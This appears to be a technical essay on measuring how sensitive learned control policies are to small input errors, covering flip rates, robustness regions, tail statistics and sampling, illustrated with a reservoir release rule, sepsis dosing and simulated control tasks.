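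Many discrete policies score every action and recommend the one with the highest score, so the scores can be used to estimate quickly how far the state must move to change the recommendation. Suppose the two best doses score 10 and 9.4, and the difference shrinks by 2 for each standard deviation that blood pressure falls. A fall of about 0.3 standard deviations should flip the recommendation, provided the scores keep changing at the same rate and no third dose overtakes both.

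*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives an exact method for finding the nearest states where the recommended action changes, for policies with discrete states. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their features. A numerical feature, such as a grid coordinate, adds the size of its change, and a categorical feature, such as a passenger's pick-up point, adds 1 if it differs. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1.

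The program starts from the state under test and queries the policy at each neighbour. If the action is the same, it goes on to that state's neighbours, and if not, it records a flip and does not search past that state. Because it visits states in order of distance, the first flips it finds are the closest ones, which Elashkin and Grumberg call minimal counterfactuals. If the search continues until no states are left, it also finds the robustness region, the connected set of states around the starting state that all lead to the same action.

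One test of the method used a game in which a taxi must collect a passenger on a small grid and deliver them. With the taxi at the passenger's location, the fully trained policy recommended a pick-up, and the robustness region contained only three states. These differed only in the destination, which has no bearing on whether to pick the passenger up. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the recommended action, as it should.

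In another state, where the taxi had to drive south towards the passenger, a half-trained policy wrongly recommended north, and a different action in every neighbouring state. After full training, the policy recommended south, and the region grew to 125 states. But even an optimal policy switches from south to west when the taxi starts one cell away. A large region therefore shows that the action stays the same over many combinations of features, but not that the nearest flip is far away, because the state may lie at the region's edge.

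The full search takes more computation as the region grows, so Elashkin and Grumberg also provide a version that stops once it has found all the nearest flips. Their distance measure depends on how the user describes the state. For example, moving the taxi by one cell counts the same as moving the passenger to a different pick-up point, however far away that is. For continuous features such as blood pressure, an analyst would have to choose a grid of values, preferably spaced according to each feature's natural variability.

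### How far apart are two actions?

A flip means only that the recommended action changed, perhaps just to the next dose level. Measuring the size of the change requires a distance between actions.

When the action is a single number, the obvious measure of change is the difference in the action's own units. An operator can directly judge Rule B's jump of 60 cubic metres per second. To compare different systems, the analyst can divide the difference by the range of the equipment. If the gates can release between 0 and 100 cubic metres per second, the jump is 60 per cent of the range. Dividing by the range of releases that the policy recommends would be misleading, because a policy that never varied by more than 1 cubic metre per second could then appear extremely sensitive.

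For other actions, subtracting one value from the other can misstate the change. A heading of 359 degrees differs from a heading of 1 degree by 2 degrees, not 358. The five vasopressor levels in the sepsis example have an order, so a change of four levels is larger than a change of one. But the steps between levels may not represent equal amounts of drug, so comparing the doses themselves is better.

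When an action has several components, some ways of combining their changes can hide a change. Suppose one compressor goes up by 30 per cent of its range and another goes down by 30 per cent. The sum of the two changes is zero, although the change matters to someone who has to start one machine and stop another. The largest change in any component is 0.3, and the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squares, is 0.42. Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of the compressor outputs in one of their analyses, so an exchange of load between machines would not change that result.

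If a model of the system exists, the analyst can instead weight each component by its physical effect. Li and van Kampen describe how an aircraft responds over one short time step T with a matrix G, which contains the rate at which each part of the aircraft's state changes with each control. The extra change in the aircraft's state after one step is approximately T · G · Δa, where Δa is the change in the action. They estimate G from data during the simulated flight to train the controller, but an analyst could also use it to judge whether a change in the controls matters physically.

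Stochastic policies require a distance between probability distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. Suppose a policy releases 20 cubic metres of water per second with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1, and a perturbation moves 0.3 of the probability from 20 to 80. The total variation distance is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if that probability moved from 20 to 30, though this would be a much smaller change for people living downstream. The Wasserstein distance accounts for this difference by multiplying each amount of probability by how far it has to move. It is 18 cubic metres per second in the first case and 3 in the second.

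The difference between mean actions is a simpler measure, but it can be zero even when the policy changes. A policy that always releases 50 has the same mean as one that releases 20 or 80 with equal probability. The right distance also depends on how people use the policy. If the screen shows only the most probable action, the recommendation can change from 20 to 80 when the probability of releasing 20 falls from 0.51 to 0.49, although the total variation distance is 0.02.

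Some changes are too small for anyone to notice or act on. If an operator never adjusts the gates for a difference of less than 5 cubic metres per second, the analyst can set a tolerance of 5 and count smaller changes as zero. Rule A's change of 1 cubic metre per second in response to a 20 million step would then count as zero, while Rule B's jump would still be counted. Rounding the display, by contrast, can make a small change look larger. On a screen that rounds to the nearest 5, a change in the release from 57.4 to 57.6 appears as a change from 55 to 60. If operators act on rounded numbers, the analyst should test the rounded policy.

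### Which feature is responsible?

Researchers often explain a policy with one of several methods that divide responsibility for the action among the features. The results can look like measurements of input sensitivity.

*SHAP* (SHapley Additive exPlanations) compares the action at one state with the average action over a background set of states. It replaces the background values with that state's values, one feature at a time, and records how the average action changes. A feature's SHAP value is the mean change from replacing it, taken over all possible replacement orders. The values add up to the difference between the action at that state and the background average.

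Rule B has only one feature, so the SHAP value of storage is the release minus the average release. Storage is at or above the threshold 16 per cent of the time, which makes the average release about 29.5. Whenever the release is 20, the SHAP value is −9.5. It is the same at 1,000 million cubic metres as at 1,199, where a tiny rise would change the recommended action. SHAP measures how much a feature contributed to the current action, so it does not show how close that action is to changing.

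Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values at 120 states, with 1,024 others as the background. The SHAP values and the derivatives mostly identified the same features as important, and pressure ranked highest in both. But with three compressors and three forecast values, the current level of one compressor ranked above the first forecast value by SHAP, while the derivatives gave the reverse order. Pressure also stood out less in the SHAP results. The scaling of the inputs may explain part of that, since SHAP values reflect how much each feature actually varies.

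The *Morris method* repeats one-at-a-time steps from different starting points across the whole range. For each feature, it computes the mean absolute change and the standard deviation of the changes. *Sensitivity Analysis* gives 4 to 10 as the usual number of repetitions, so 33 features need at most 340 evaluations.

Suppose the reservoir's storage ranges from 300 to 1,500 million cubic metres and the method moves it in steps of 400 million. Rule A's release rises by 20 on each of the three steps, while Rule B's changes by 0, 0 and 60. The average change is 20 for both rules, but the standard deviation is 0 for Rule A and about 28 for Rule B. The standard deviation shows that Rule B responds unevenly, but it doesn't reveal a jump. A third rule that holds the release at 20 up to 1,100 million and then raises it steadily to 80 at 1,500 million would give the same results as Rule B, even though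 a gauge error of 5 million would never change its release by more than 0.75.

*Variance-based methods* measure how much of the action's variance each feature accounts for. The first-order Sobol index of feature i is

V(E[a | sᵢ]) / V(a)

To compute the first-order index for storage, the analyst fixes storage at one value, averages the release over all the other features, and measures how much that average varies as storage changes. The total-order index also includes storage's effects in combination with other features. Estimating both indices for all N features takes about n(N + 2) evaluations, where n is the base sample size, typically at least 1,000. With 33 features and n = 1,000, that is about 35,000 evaluations. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, outliers, heavy tails and outputs that cluster around several values can bias the indices. Rule B's release takes only two values, which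 is an extreme case of such clustering.

These indices cover the whole range of operation, while a local version computes the variance around the current state. Repeating the local calculation over time shows how a policy's use of information changes. In *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019) applied time-varying sensitivity analysis to policies for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply water to farms and cities. Quinn and colleagues observe that water managers tend to prefer simple fixed rules because nonlinear policies are hard to interpret.

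The optimised policies used the same information as the government's guidelines but did better on every objective. They coordinated and adapted their use of that information as conditions changed. The importance of each piece of information varied considerably between policies, depending on how each one balanced the competing objectives.

Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a training exercise based on the Red River system, describes the technique as a local variance-based analysis plotted over time. One standard way to do such an analysis uses the derivatives at the current state:

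V(a) ≈ Σᵢ (∂π/∂sᵢ)² V(sᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (∂π/∂sᵢ)(∂π/∂sⱼ) Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variance. In the car example, the gap and the speed each contribute 1 and the covariance term contributes −1.8, for a total of 0.2. The gap and the speed therefore each account for 500 per cent of the variance, and the covariance term for −900 per cent. The shares add up to 100 per cent, but they are hard to interpret when features are strongly correlated.

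Even with uncorrelated features, a share of the variance does not show how large a rare jump is. Rule A and Rule B each have only one feature, storage, so it accounts for all the variance in both, even though one rule changes gradually and the other jumps by 60. Suppose a downstream flood alarm, unrelated to storage, adds 60 cubic metres per second to Rule A's release on one day in a thousand. Storage contributes a variance of 100 and the alarm 3.6, so the alarm's share is about 3.5 per cent. An alarm that added 6 cubic metres per second on 11 per cent of days would have almost the same share.

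## Why can the median and the upper tail disagree?

In the reservoir test, a step of 20 million cubic metres, or 0.1 standard deviations, changes Rule A's release by 1 cubic metre per second at every state. For Rule B, the larger of the changes from a step up and a step down is 60 cubic metres per second if storage is within 20 million cubic metres of the 1,200 million threshold, and zero otherwise. If storage is normally distributed, it is in that range about 4.8 per cent of the time, or 18 days a year.

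| Summary of the change in release (m³/s) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 2.9 |
| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 60 |

Rule B is less sensitive than Rule A by the median and the 95th percentile, but more sensitive by the mean and the 99th percentile. Both rankings are correct because they reflect different days. The median reflects an ordinary day, when a wrong gauge reading doesn't change Rule B's release. The 99th percentile reflects the few days when the same wrong reading quadruples the release or cuts it by three-quarters. Those days also affect the mean, but the mean doesn't show how large the changes on them are, since a rule that changed by 2.9 at every state would have the same mean as Rule B.

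### How often does a step cross a threshold?

Let t be the threshold in standard deviations from the mean, and let f be the probability density of the standardised states. A step of ε in one direction or the other crosses the threshold if the state lies between t − ε and t + ε. The share of such states is the area under f over that band. If the band is narrow, f is nearly constant across it, so the area is close to width times height:

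flip rate ≈ 2ε · f(t)

For Rule B, t is 1 and the normal density there is 0.242.

| Step (million m³) | ε | Flip rate | Days a year | Change in release at a flip (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (gauge error) | 0.025 | 1.2% | 4 | 60 |
| 12 (one-day change) | 0.06 | 2.9% | 11 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4.8% | 18 | 60 |

The height of the jump does not appear in the formula, so a smaller step makes jumps rarer but no smaller.

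A quantile can therefore change abruptly with the step. The 99th percentile is 60 only if more than 1 per cent of states flip. Reducing the step from 5 million cubic metres to 4 million lowers the flip rate to 0.97 per cent and the 99th percentile from 60 to 0. Increasing the step from 20 million to 21 million raises the 95th percentile from 0 to 60. The median stays at 0 until half the states flip, which takes a step of about 210 million. So the median and the 99th percentile rank the two rules in opposite orders for every step between about 4 million and 210 million. The mean of the largest 1 per cent of responses is steadier, falling only from 60 to 58 when the step shrinks from 5 million to 4 million.

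The factor of 2 in the formula comes from testing both directions. A real gauge errs in one direction at a time, and some of its errors are tiny. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ε, their average size is about 0.8ε, and the flip rate is about 0.8ε · f(t). For the reservoir's gauge that is 0.5 per cent, or about two days a year. For Rule B, drawing one random error per state would give a 99th percentile of 0, while testing both directions would give 60.

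The percentiles also depend on where the threshold lies. If Rule B switched at 1,480 million cubic metres, just below the reservoir's capacity, a step of 20 million would change the recommended action in only 0.45 per cent of states. Both the 95th and the 99th percentile would be 0, even though the action would still jump when the reservoir was nearly full. A short record might contain none of these states.

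With several thresholds, the bands around them add up as long as they don't overlap:

flip rate ≈ 2ε · (f(t₁) + f(t₂) + … )

Suppose the operator's screen rounds Rule A's release to the nearest 5 cubic metres per second. The displayed release then changes in jumps of 5, at thresholds half a standard deviation apart. With a step of 0.1 standard deviations, it changes only for states in a band 0.2 wide around each threshold, or about 40 per cent of states. Rounding therefore lowers the median change from 1 to 0, which makes the rule look less sensitive, even though it raises the 95th percentile from 1 to 5.

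When a policy has many features, the flip rate depends heavily on the direction of the perturbation. Suppose a policy adds up 33 independent, standardised features and divides the sum by √33, so that the result has a standard deviation of 1. It changes its recommendation when the result passes 1. Random independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every feature flip about 2 per cent of states. If instead every feature moves by 0.1 in the direction that pushes the result towards the threshold, the result moves by 0.1 × √33, or 0.57, and 28 per cent of states flip. The median response is 0 in both tests because fewer than half of the states flip.

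### Which learned policies have jumps?

A decision tree compares features with thresholds, one after another, and returns a fixed action at the end of each path. A small change in the state therefore has no effect on the action unless it crosses a threshold, where the action can jump. Engineers often choose trees because people can read them, and sometimes fit a tree to imitate a trained neural network.

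*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distills a network that balances a pole into a decision tree. The number of leaves determines how many levels of force the tree can apply. The network holds the pole upright, but the tree cannot hold it perfectly still, so the evaluation includes the largest angle the pole reaches and how often the force changes sign.

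Programs with if-then rules behave in the same way. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly revise short programs for landing a simulated spacecraft. In the printed, simplified version of the best program, the main engine fires when the craft descends faster than a limit that depends on its height. The limit is 1.0 at heights above 0.6, 0.5 at middle heights and 0.2 near the ground, all in the simulator's units. A craft descending at 0.7 therefore doesn't brake just above a height of 0.6 but fires its main engine just below it.

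This program landed successfully in 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 60 per cent for a neural network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two policies. The network's smooth policy handles unusual situations better, while the program's sharp boundaries allow precise manoeuvres but also abrupt failures.

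That is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by perturbing the inputs. Both policies choose from the same four engine commands, so the network's chosen command must also change abruptly at some inputs, although the probabilities behind it can vary smoothly. The success rates are weak evidence because Guo and colleagues scored each program on ten episodes during the search, so 70 and 60 per cent differ by one landing.

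A jump can also have a practical purpose. *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a generated stock-ordering rule that places no order when stock is only slightly below its target and never orders more than a fixed maximum. If such a rule orders the whole shortfall once it reaches 40 units, one unit missing from the stock count can change the order from 0 to 40. But while the shortfall stays above the maximum, a miscount doesn't change the order.

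If a policy scores every discrete action and recommends the highest-scoring one, its recommendation jumps between actions even if the scores are smooth. As storage rises, the score for a large release may gradually approach the score for a small one. The policy keeps recommending the small release until the two scores cross, then switches to the large one.

Continuous actions can also jump. Networks for continuous control often keep the action within the equipment's limits by passing their final number through a function that flattens out at those limits. If that number is far from the middle of the function's range at most states, the output is *saturated*, meaning that the action stays at one limit and hardly reacts to any input. The action moves from one limit to the other in the narrow band where the number passes through the middle, and there the response can be very large.

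### Why the best policy may use only the extremes

Training can also produce a policy that jumps because jumping earns the most reward. Control engineers call a policy that switches between the largest and smallest possible action *bang-bang*. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result from optimal control, to explain when such a policy is best.

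Suppose the action a can take any value from −1 to 1 and affects the system in proportion to its size. At each moment, let q be the rate at which a larger action improves future reward, and let c(a) be the penalty for the action itself. The best action maximises q · a − c(a).

| Cost of the action | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | −1 if q is negative, 1 if q is positive |
| Its size, \|a\| | −1 if q is below −1, 1 if q is above 1, and 0 in between |
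| Its square, a² | q/2, but never beyond −1 or 1 |

Without a cost, q · a is linear in the action a, so its maximum over an interval is at one end. A small change in the state that turns q from slightly negative to slightly positive therefore moves the action across its full range. A cost proportional to the action's size splits this jump into two smaller ones, and a squared cost makes the action change gradually with q instead.

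Many simulated robot tasks have no penalty on actions. Seyde and colleagues trained policies with four learning algorithms and compared ordinary versions, which could choose any force, with versions restricted to the minimum and maximum force. The restricted policies usually scored about as well. On several tasks, the unrestricted policies also came to use the extremes during training.

In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright and large actions reduce the reward, the unrestricted policy switched between extreme forces to swing the pole up, then used forces near zero to keep it balanced. A policy like this resembles Rule B in some states and Rule A in others, so its median sensitivity could depend mostly on how much of the test record comes from balancing.

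Seyde and colleagues also degraded the sensors, for instance with noise and delays, and the two kinds of policy still scored similarly. They suggest that the robot's body smooths out the jumps, since a heavy limb can't follow a rapidly switching motor. But some of the unrestricted policies had also learned to switch between extremes, so the comparison is partly between two bang-bang controllers.

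The same argument applies to dams. In *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change*, Di Girolami, Gaïgi and colleagues (2025) computed the best policy for a mountain dam whose operator earns money from electricity, pays penalties when the water is too high or too low, and faces storms that arrive in clusters. The spillway could open to any degree between a minimum and a maximum, but in the solution it was always at one or the other. The release enters their equations in proportion to its size and has no cost of its own, as in the first row of the table.

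Their policy is a more realistic version of Rule B, with a threshold that depends on a second feature. The spillway opens fully at a lower water level when storms are more likely. An operator would have to estimate that likelihood from recent rainfall, and a small change in this estimate could switch the spillway from minimum to maximum even if the water level stayed the same. Di Girolami and colleagues computed the policy numerically instead of learning it, but a learning algorithm that solved the same problem well would have to reproduce the switch.

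### When smooth policies become steep

The slope that a neural network produces in place of a jump can be wide or narrow, and its width determines both the median and the upper tail. Take the smooth version of Rule B again, but let its width w vary:

release = 20 + 60 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1,200)/w))

Here x is storage in millions of cubic metres. With a step of 20 million, the responses are:

| Width w (million m³) | Median change (m³/s) | 99th percentile (m³/s) |
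|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 59 |

All three curves run from about 20 to about 80. The wide curve spreads the rise over many states, so its median sensitivity is higher than Rule B's and slightly higher than Rule A's, but its upper tail is light. Making the curve steeper lowers the median and raises the 99th percentile, so a designer who selected policies by median sensitivity would choose the steepest curve.

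When the best policy has a jump, training tends to steepen the curve, because a gradual slope gives the wrong action on both sides of the jump. *Neural Paging* (2026) concerns policies that decide what a language model keeps in its limited working context. It notes that a large enough network can imitate any smooth policy as closely as desired, but that the best policy for discrete decisions may have sharp boundaries. The network then learns a smooth substitute, which can leave a noticeable error.

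Networks can also become steep when the task doesn't require it, as in Mysore and colleagues' toy problem, where the best policy was a straight line.

Mathematical results about networks sometimes ignore jumps because the system almost never lands exactly on one. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) allows the best policy to have jumps, provided that the system has zero probability of being exactly at one when a decision is due. Rule B satisfies that condition because storage is continuous and so has zero probability of being exactly 1,200 million cubic metres. But storage still has a 4.8 per cent probability of being within 20 million cubic metres of that value. The condition is useful for studying whether training converges to the best policy, but it does not determine how often a small error changes the action.

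### Near-ties

Where a policy switches between two actions because their values cross, the states near the switch are near-ties, so a flip there costs little return. Suppose that releasing 80 instead of 20 is worth k · (z − t), where z is storage in standard deviations, t is the threshold and k is a constant. A wrong reading of size ε can flip the recommendation only if storage is within ε of the threshold, so it costs at most k · ε, and k · ε/2 on average. Multiplying by the flip rate gives the average loss per decision, if every error goes in the harmful direction:

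average loss ≈ 2ε · f(t) × k · ε/2 = k · f(t) · ε²

The loss shrinks with the square of the step. If k is $2 million, a step of 0.1 costs about $4,800 per decision and a step of 0.05 costs about $1,200. Halving the step also halves the number of flips, but each remaining flip still changes the release by 60.

The calculation assumes that the policy switches where the true values cross. If they cross at 1,100 million cubic metres but Rule B switches at 1,200 million, the larger release is worth about 1 million dollars more than the smaller one at the switch. Errors that reduce the release then cost about that much, while errors that increase it save about as much because they correct the policy's mistake. Near-ties in a network's estimated values are therefore harmless only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. The values also have to include everything that matters to the people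 involved, such as the trouble of reversing a release an hour later.

When actions are exactly tied for best, an arbitrarily small change can alter the policy's choice. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves this for changes in the reward. If m actions are equally good and the policy picks one at random, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only best choice. The policy then shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, which is half when two actions are tied and more when the tie is larger. The proof keeps the state fixed, but a small change in the state can also break a tie if it changes the values of the actions unequally.

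Learning itself repeatedly changes which action a policy prefers when the top actions have similar values. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), using networks that were learning to play Atari games. A single update typically changed the highest-valued action in about 10 per cent of game states. They had also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates that much change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

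In the game Pong, each update still changed the recommended action in about 5 per cent of states after the score had stopped improving. Near-ties between action values would produce changes that don't affect the score, and a learning method that widens the gaps between those values made the changes substantially less frequent. But near-ties are not the whole explanation, because most changes were between actions with different effects, and replacing the deep network with a linear model sharply reduced how often they occurred. Schaul and colleagues think the main cause is noisy training combined with a network in which each update can alter the values in every state.

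Churn results from changes in the network, so the 10 per cent figure is not a flip rate in the sense used here. The size of a typical update also cannot be used to estimate the size of a typical sensor error.

The LessWrong post *jitters no evidence of stupidity in rl* argues that a game-playing policy isn't necessarily bad because it twitches back and forth. Movement carries no penalty, and doing nothing is only one of many possible actions, so nothing favors holding still when the choice doesn't matter. In Breakout, a game in which a paddle returns a ball, a policy can move the paddle erratically while the ball is far away without losing any points. One reply compares this to a noisy estimate of the difference between two values that keeps crossing zero.

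Another reply objects that a good estimate of the values should barely change when the screen barely changes, and that a recommendation that depends on the shade of one pixel suggests the network has learned something spurious. The post's author recalls that the paddle moves more smoothly when the ball is near, which would support the idea of indifference, but nobody in the discussion had measured this.

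Either explanation could account for a pattern in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026) computed weekly plans for dividing electricity production between a hydropower reservoir in New Zealand's Waitaki catchment and thermal power stations. The plans that put extra weight on avoiding very high costs had a sharper boundary between using some hydropower and using none. At high lake levels in the wet season, their recommendations also varied irregularly, and the division could change greatly with a small change in stored water or from one week to the next.

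A patchwork has many thresholds close together, so small errors would often flip the recommendation in that part of the year. Khojaste and colleagues call the pattern apparent ambivalence and suspect that their optimisation problem becomes numerically delicate as risk aversion increases. Plentiful water might also make the choice between the two sources unimportant. Comparing the expected costs of neighbouring recommendations at the same state would show whether they are nearly equal. If they are, the planners could replace the patchwork with a single recommendation at little extra cost.

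## How can the upper tail be estimated reliably?

The reservoir has only one feature, so the test gives one response per state. Suppose the policy also receives nine features that it ignores, such as air temperature and the price of electricity. Changing one feature at a time then gives ten responses per state. With a step of 0.1 standard deviations, Rule B's recommendation flips at 4.8 per cent of states when storage changes, and at none when any other feature changes.

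Only 0.48 per cent of the pooled responses are flips, so their 99th percentile is 0. But the largest response is 60 cubic metres per second at 4.8 per cent of states, so the 99th percentile of the per-state maxima is 60.

The pooled 99th percentile depends on how many features the policy ignores. With four features, flips make up 1.2 per cent of the pooled responses, and the 99th percentile is 60. Adding a fifth feature that the policy ignores lowers the share to 0.97 per cent and the percentile to 0, although the policy behaves as before.

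Computing a separate percentile for each feature would solve this problem but can miss flips that are spread across features. If each of ten features flips the recommendation at a different 0.6 per cent of states, every feature has a 99th percentile of 0, yet 6 per cent of states have a flip. Taking the largest response across features at each state, then summarising over states, is safer. The separate results still help identify which feature caused a jump.

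The largest response found at a state can only stay the same or grow as the analyst tries more perturbations, so a fair comparison of two policies uses the same number of perturbations for both.

### Rare states and rare perturbations

One policy might change its recommended action under every perturbation at 1 per cent of states and never elsewhere, while another might change its action under 1 per cent of perturbations at every state. If each state is tested with one random perturbation, both have a flip rate of 1 per cent. Distinguishing them requires testing many perturbations at each state. The difference matters because an engineer could list the dangerous states only for the first policy, since the second could flip at any state.

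*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that a classifier's loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of the perturbations around one input. The same definition works for the change in a policy's recommended action. Setting ρ to 0 gives the worst case, apart from perturbations that have zero probability.

The choice of ρ makes a large difference for Rule B. Suppose the gauge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 million cubic metres:

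| Share of errors ignored (ρ) | Distance from the threshold at which the response is still 60 (million m³) | Share of states |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up to 6.4 | 1.6% |
| 1% | up to 11.6 | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | up to 15.5 | 3.7% |
| 0 | any | 100% |

The last row follows from the normal distribution, which gives even enormous errors a tiny but nonzero probability. A worst case is meaningful only if the errors are bounded.

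Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare perturbations cause many of the drawbacks of requiring worst-case robustness, so they ignore a small share of perturbations at each input and average the results over all inputs. For input sensitivity, that average would hide the rare dangerous states, so the analyst needs a second quantile, taken over states.

Ignoring the rarest perturbations makes sense for random gauge errors but not for an attacker, who would look for them. Reliability under random perturbations doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness, or vice versa. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), an earlier method that trained classifiers with random perturbations made them more reliable under those perturbations but left their worst-case robustness near zero. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of training robust classifiers, scores each method on both measures.

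### Four ways to summarise the tail

Once each state has a single response, the analyst can summarise the tail by a quantile, the share of states above a tolerance, the maximum, or the mean of the worst few per cent, which is known in finance as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

| Summary of the change in release (step of 20 million m³) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile (m³/s) | 1 | 0 |
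| Share of states with a change above 5 m³/s | 0% | 4.8% |
| Maximum (m³/s) | 1 | 60 |
| Mean of the worst 5% (m³/s) | 1 | 58 |

If q is the 95th percentile, the mean of the worst 5 per cent is

CVaR = q + E[max(S − q, 0)] / 0.05

For Rule B, q is 0 and the mean response is 2.9, so the result is 2.9 / 0.05, or 58. Flips make up 4.8 percentage points of the worst 5%, and zeros make up the other 0.2.

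A quantile does not depend on how large the responses above it are. If a faulty branch in Rule B's program produced jumps of 100 instead of 60 at half a per cent of states, the 99th percentile would stay at 60, while the mean of the worst 1 per cent would rise from 60 to 80. The share of responses above a tolerance is the easiest figure to explain to an operator, but changes of 6 and 60 count equally if both exceed the tolerance. The maximum tends to rise with the number of states tested, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

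Quantiles can also be unstable when the actions jump. In a random sample of 1,000 states, Rule B would flip at about 48, usually between 41 and 55. The sample's 95th percentile would be 60 if there were at least 51 flips, as in nearly four samples in ten, and 0 otherwise. The mean of the worst 5 per cent would vary less, usually falling between 49 and 60.

### How many states are enough?

The response of a randomly drawn state is below the true 99th percentile with probability at most 0.99, so the probability that the responses of n independent states are all below it is at most 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the largest response among 299 states is at least the true 99th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. The same confidence for the 99.9th percentile requires 2,995 states.

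By the same arithmetic, an analyst who tests 299 independent states and finds no flips can be 95 per cent confident that the flip rate is below 1 per cent. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of states.

The largest of 299 responses may be far above the 99th percentile, so it is only a cautious upper limit. Testing more states narrows the range in which the percentile is likely to lie. With 1,000 states, the true 99th percentile lies between the 17th-largest and the 4th-largest response with about 96 per cent confidence.

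The smaller a probability is, the more samples it takes to estimate precisely. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10 per cent takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. By this rule, estimating Rule B's flip rate takes about 2,000 states, while estimating a flip rate of one in a million would take 100 million.

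### Why ten years of daily records may not be enough

Ten years contain 3,650 days, but storage changes little from one day to the next. When the reservoir enters the band around Rule B's threshold, it usually stays there for several days. At a flip rate of 4.8 per cent, the record contains about 177 flip days. If those days were independent, the flip rate would have a standard error of about 7 per cent of its value, but if they came in only 20 independent spells, the standard error would be about 22 per cent.

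The analyst can estimate the uncertainty in the tail figure by resampling whole episodes. For sepsis, an episode is one patient's stay. The analyst draws as many stays as the record contains, with replacement, keeps every state from each stay drawn, and recomputes the tail figure. After repeating this at least 1,000 times, the analyst takes the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. Resampling individual states instead would treat one patient's readings as if they came from many patients, which usually makes the range too narrow.

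A reservoir has no natural episodes, but years are a reasonable substitute. Ten years give only ten units to resample, so the range will be rough. Resampling also can't create events missing from the record. If no state flipped, every resample gives a flip rate of 0, so the range is 0 to 0. The limit of 3 divided by the sample size then reflects the uncertainty better, provided the analyst counts independent episodes instead of states.

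A low flip rate per recommendation can also mean a much higher rate per patient stay. A patient treated for three days, with a decision every four hours, receives 18 recommendations. If 1 per cent of recommendations would flip, independently of each other, about 17 per cent of such stays would include at least one flip. If flips cluster in a few patients at the same overall rate, fewer stays are affected, but each affected stay has more flips.

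### Which states should the test use?

The 4.8 per cent figure comes from logged storage, which reflects whatever rule ran the reservoir at the time. Rule B would produce a different record. If inflow stays at 50 cubic metres per second, storage rises by 2.6 million cubic metres a day below the threshold, where Rule B releases 20 cubic metres per second, and falls by the same amount above it, where Rule B releases 80. Once storage reaches the threshold of 1,200 million cubic metres, it stays within about 3 million of it, and a step of 20 million flips the recommendation every day.

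Logged states can greatly understate how often a policy would encounter states where a small change switches its recommended action. States from a simulation run under the policy avoid this problem, but they are only as realistic as the simulator. In patient care, analysts usually have to combine logged states with a simulation because they can't try an untested policy on the ward.

Stress cases, such as floods and a nearly full reservoir, show what the policy does when an error would do the most damage. The analyst picked these states on purpose, so their flip rate does not describe ordinary operation and should be reported separately.

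The analyst can correct for deliberate selection if the selection probabilities are known. Suppose the analyst tests 500 states with storage between 1,150 and 1,250 million cubic metres, a range that covers 12.1 per cent of days, and 500 states from outside that range. If 40 per cent of the first group flip and none of the second group do, the estimated overall flip rate is 0.121 × 0.40, or 4.8 per cent, with a standard error of about 5.5 per cent of that estimate. A plain random sample would need about 6,500 states to be as precise.

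This is a simple form of *importance sampling*, which draws more samples where the event is common and weights each one to correct for the uneven sampling. The weight is the state's probability in operation divided by its probability in the test. A state that is common in operation but almost never drawn in the test gets a very large weight, so one such state can dominate the estimate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses this when setting a high-confidence limit on how often a control system fails from a given set of starting states. The method first uses a statistical model to find the region of the set where failures are likely. It then draws samples from both that region and the ordinary distribution, which keeps every sample's importance weight below a fixed value.

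### Fitting a curve to the largest responses

Another approach is to fit a probability curve to the measured responses and extrapolate, but a curve fitted to most of the data can be badly wrong in the tail. Rule B's responses have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 12.9. A normal curve with these values puts the 99th percentile at 33 instead of 60, and the probability of a change above 50 at about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 21.

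Estimates of the tail can also be too high. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates how often an earth slope with uneven soil strength would fail. A lognormal curve fitted to ordinary simulations gave a failure probability of 0.24 per cent, 2.7 times the 0.091 per cent from importance sampling. A fast substitute model fitted to the same simulations overestimated the probability by a factor of 1.7, and an accurate estimate required data from the failure region.

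Extreme value theory estimates the upper tail from only the largest observations. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper bound, so it suits a quantity with a maximum.

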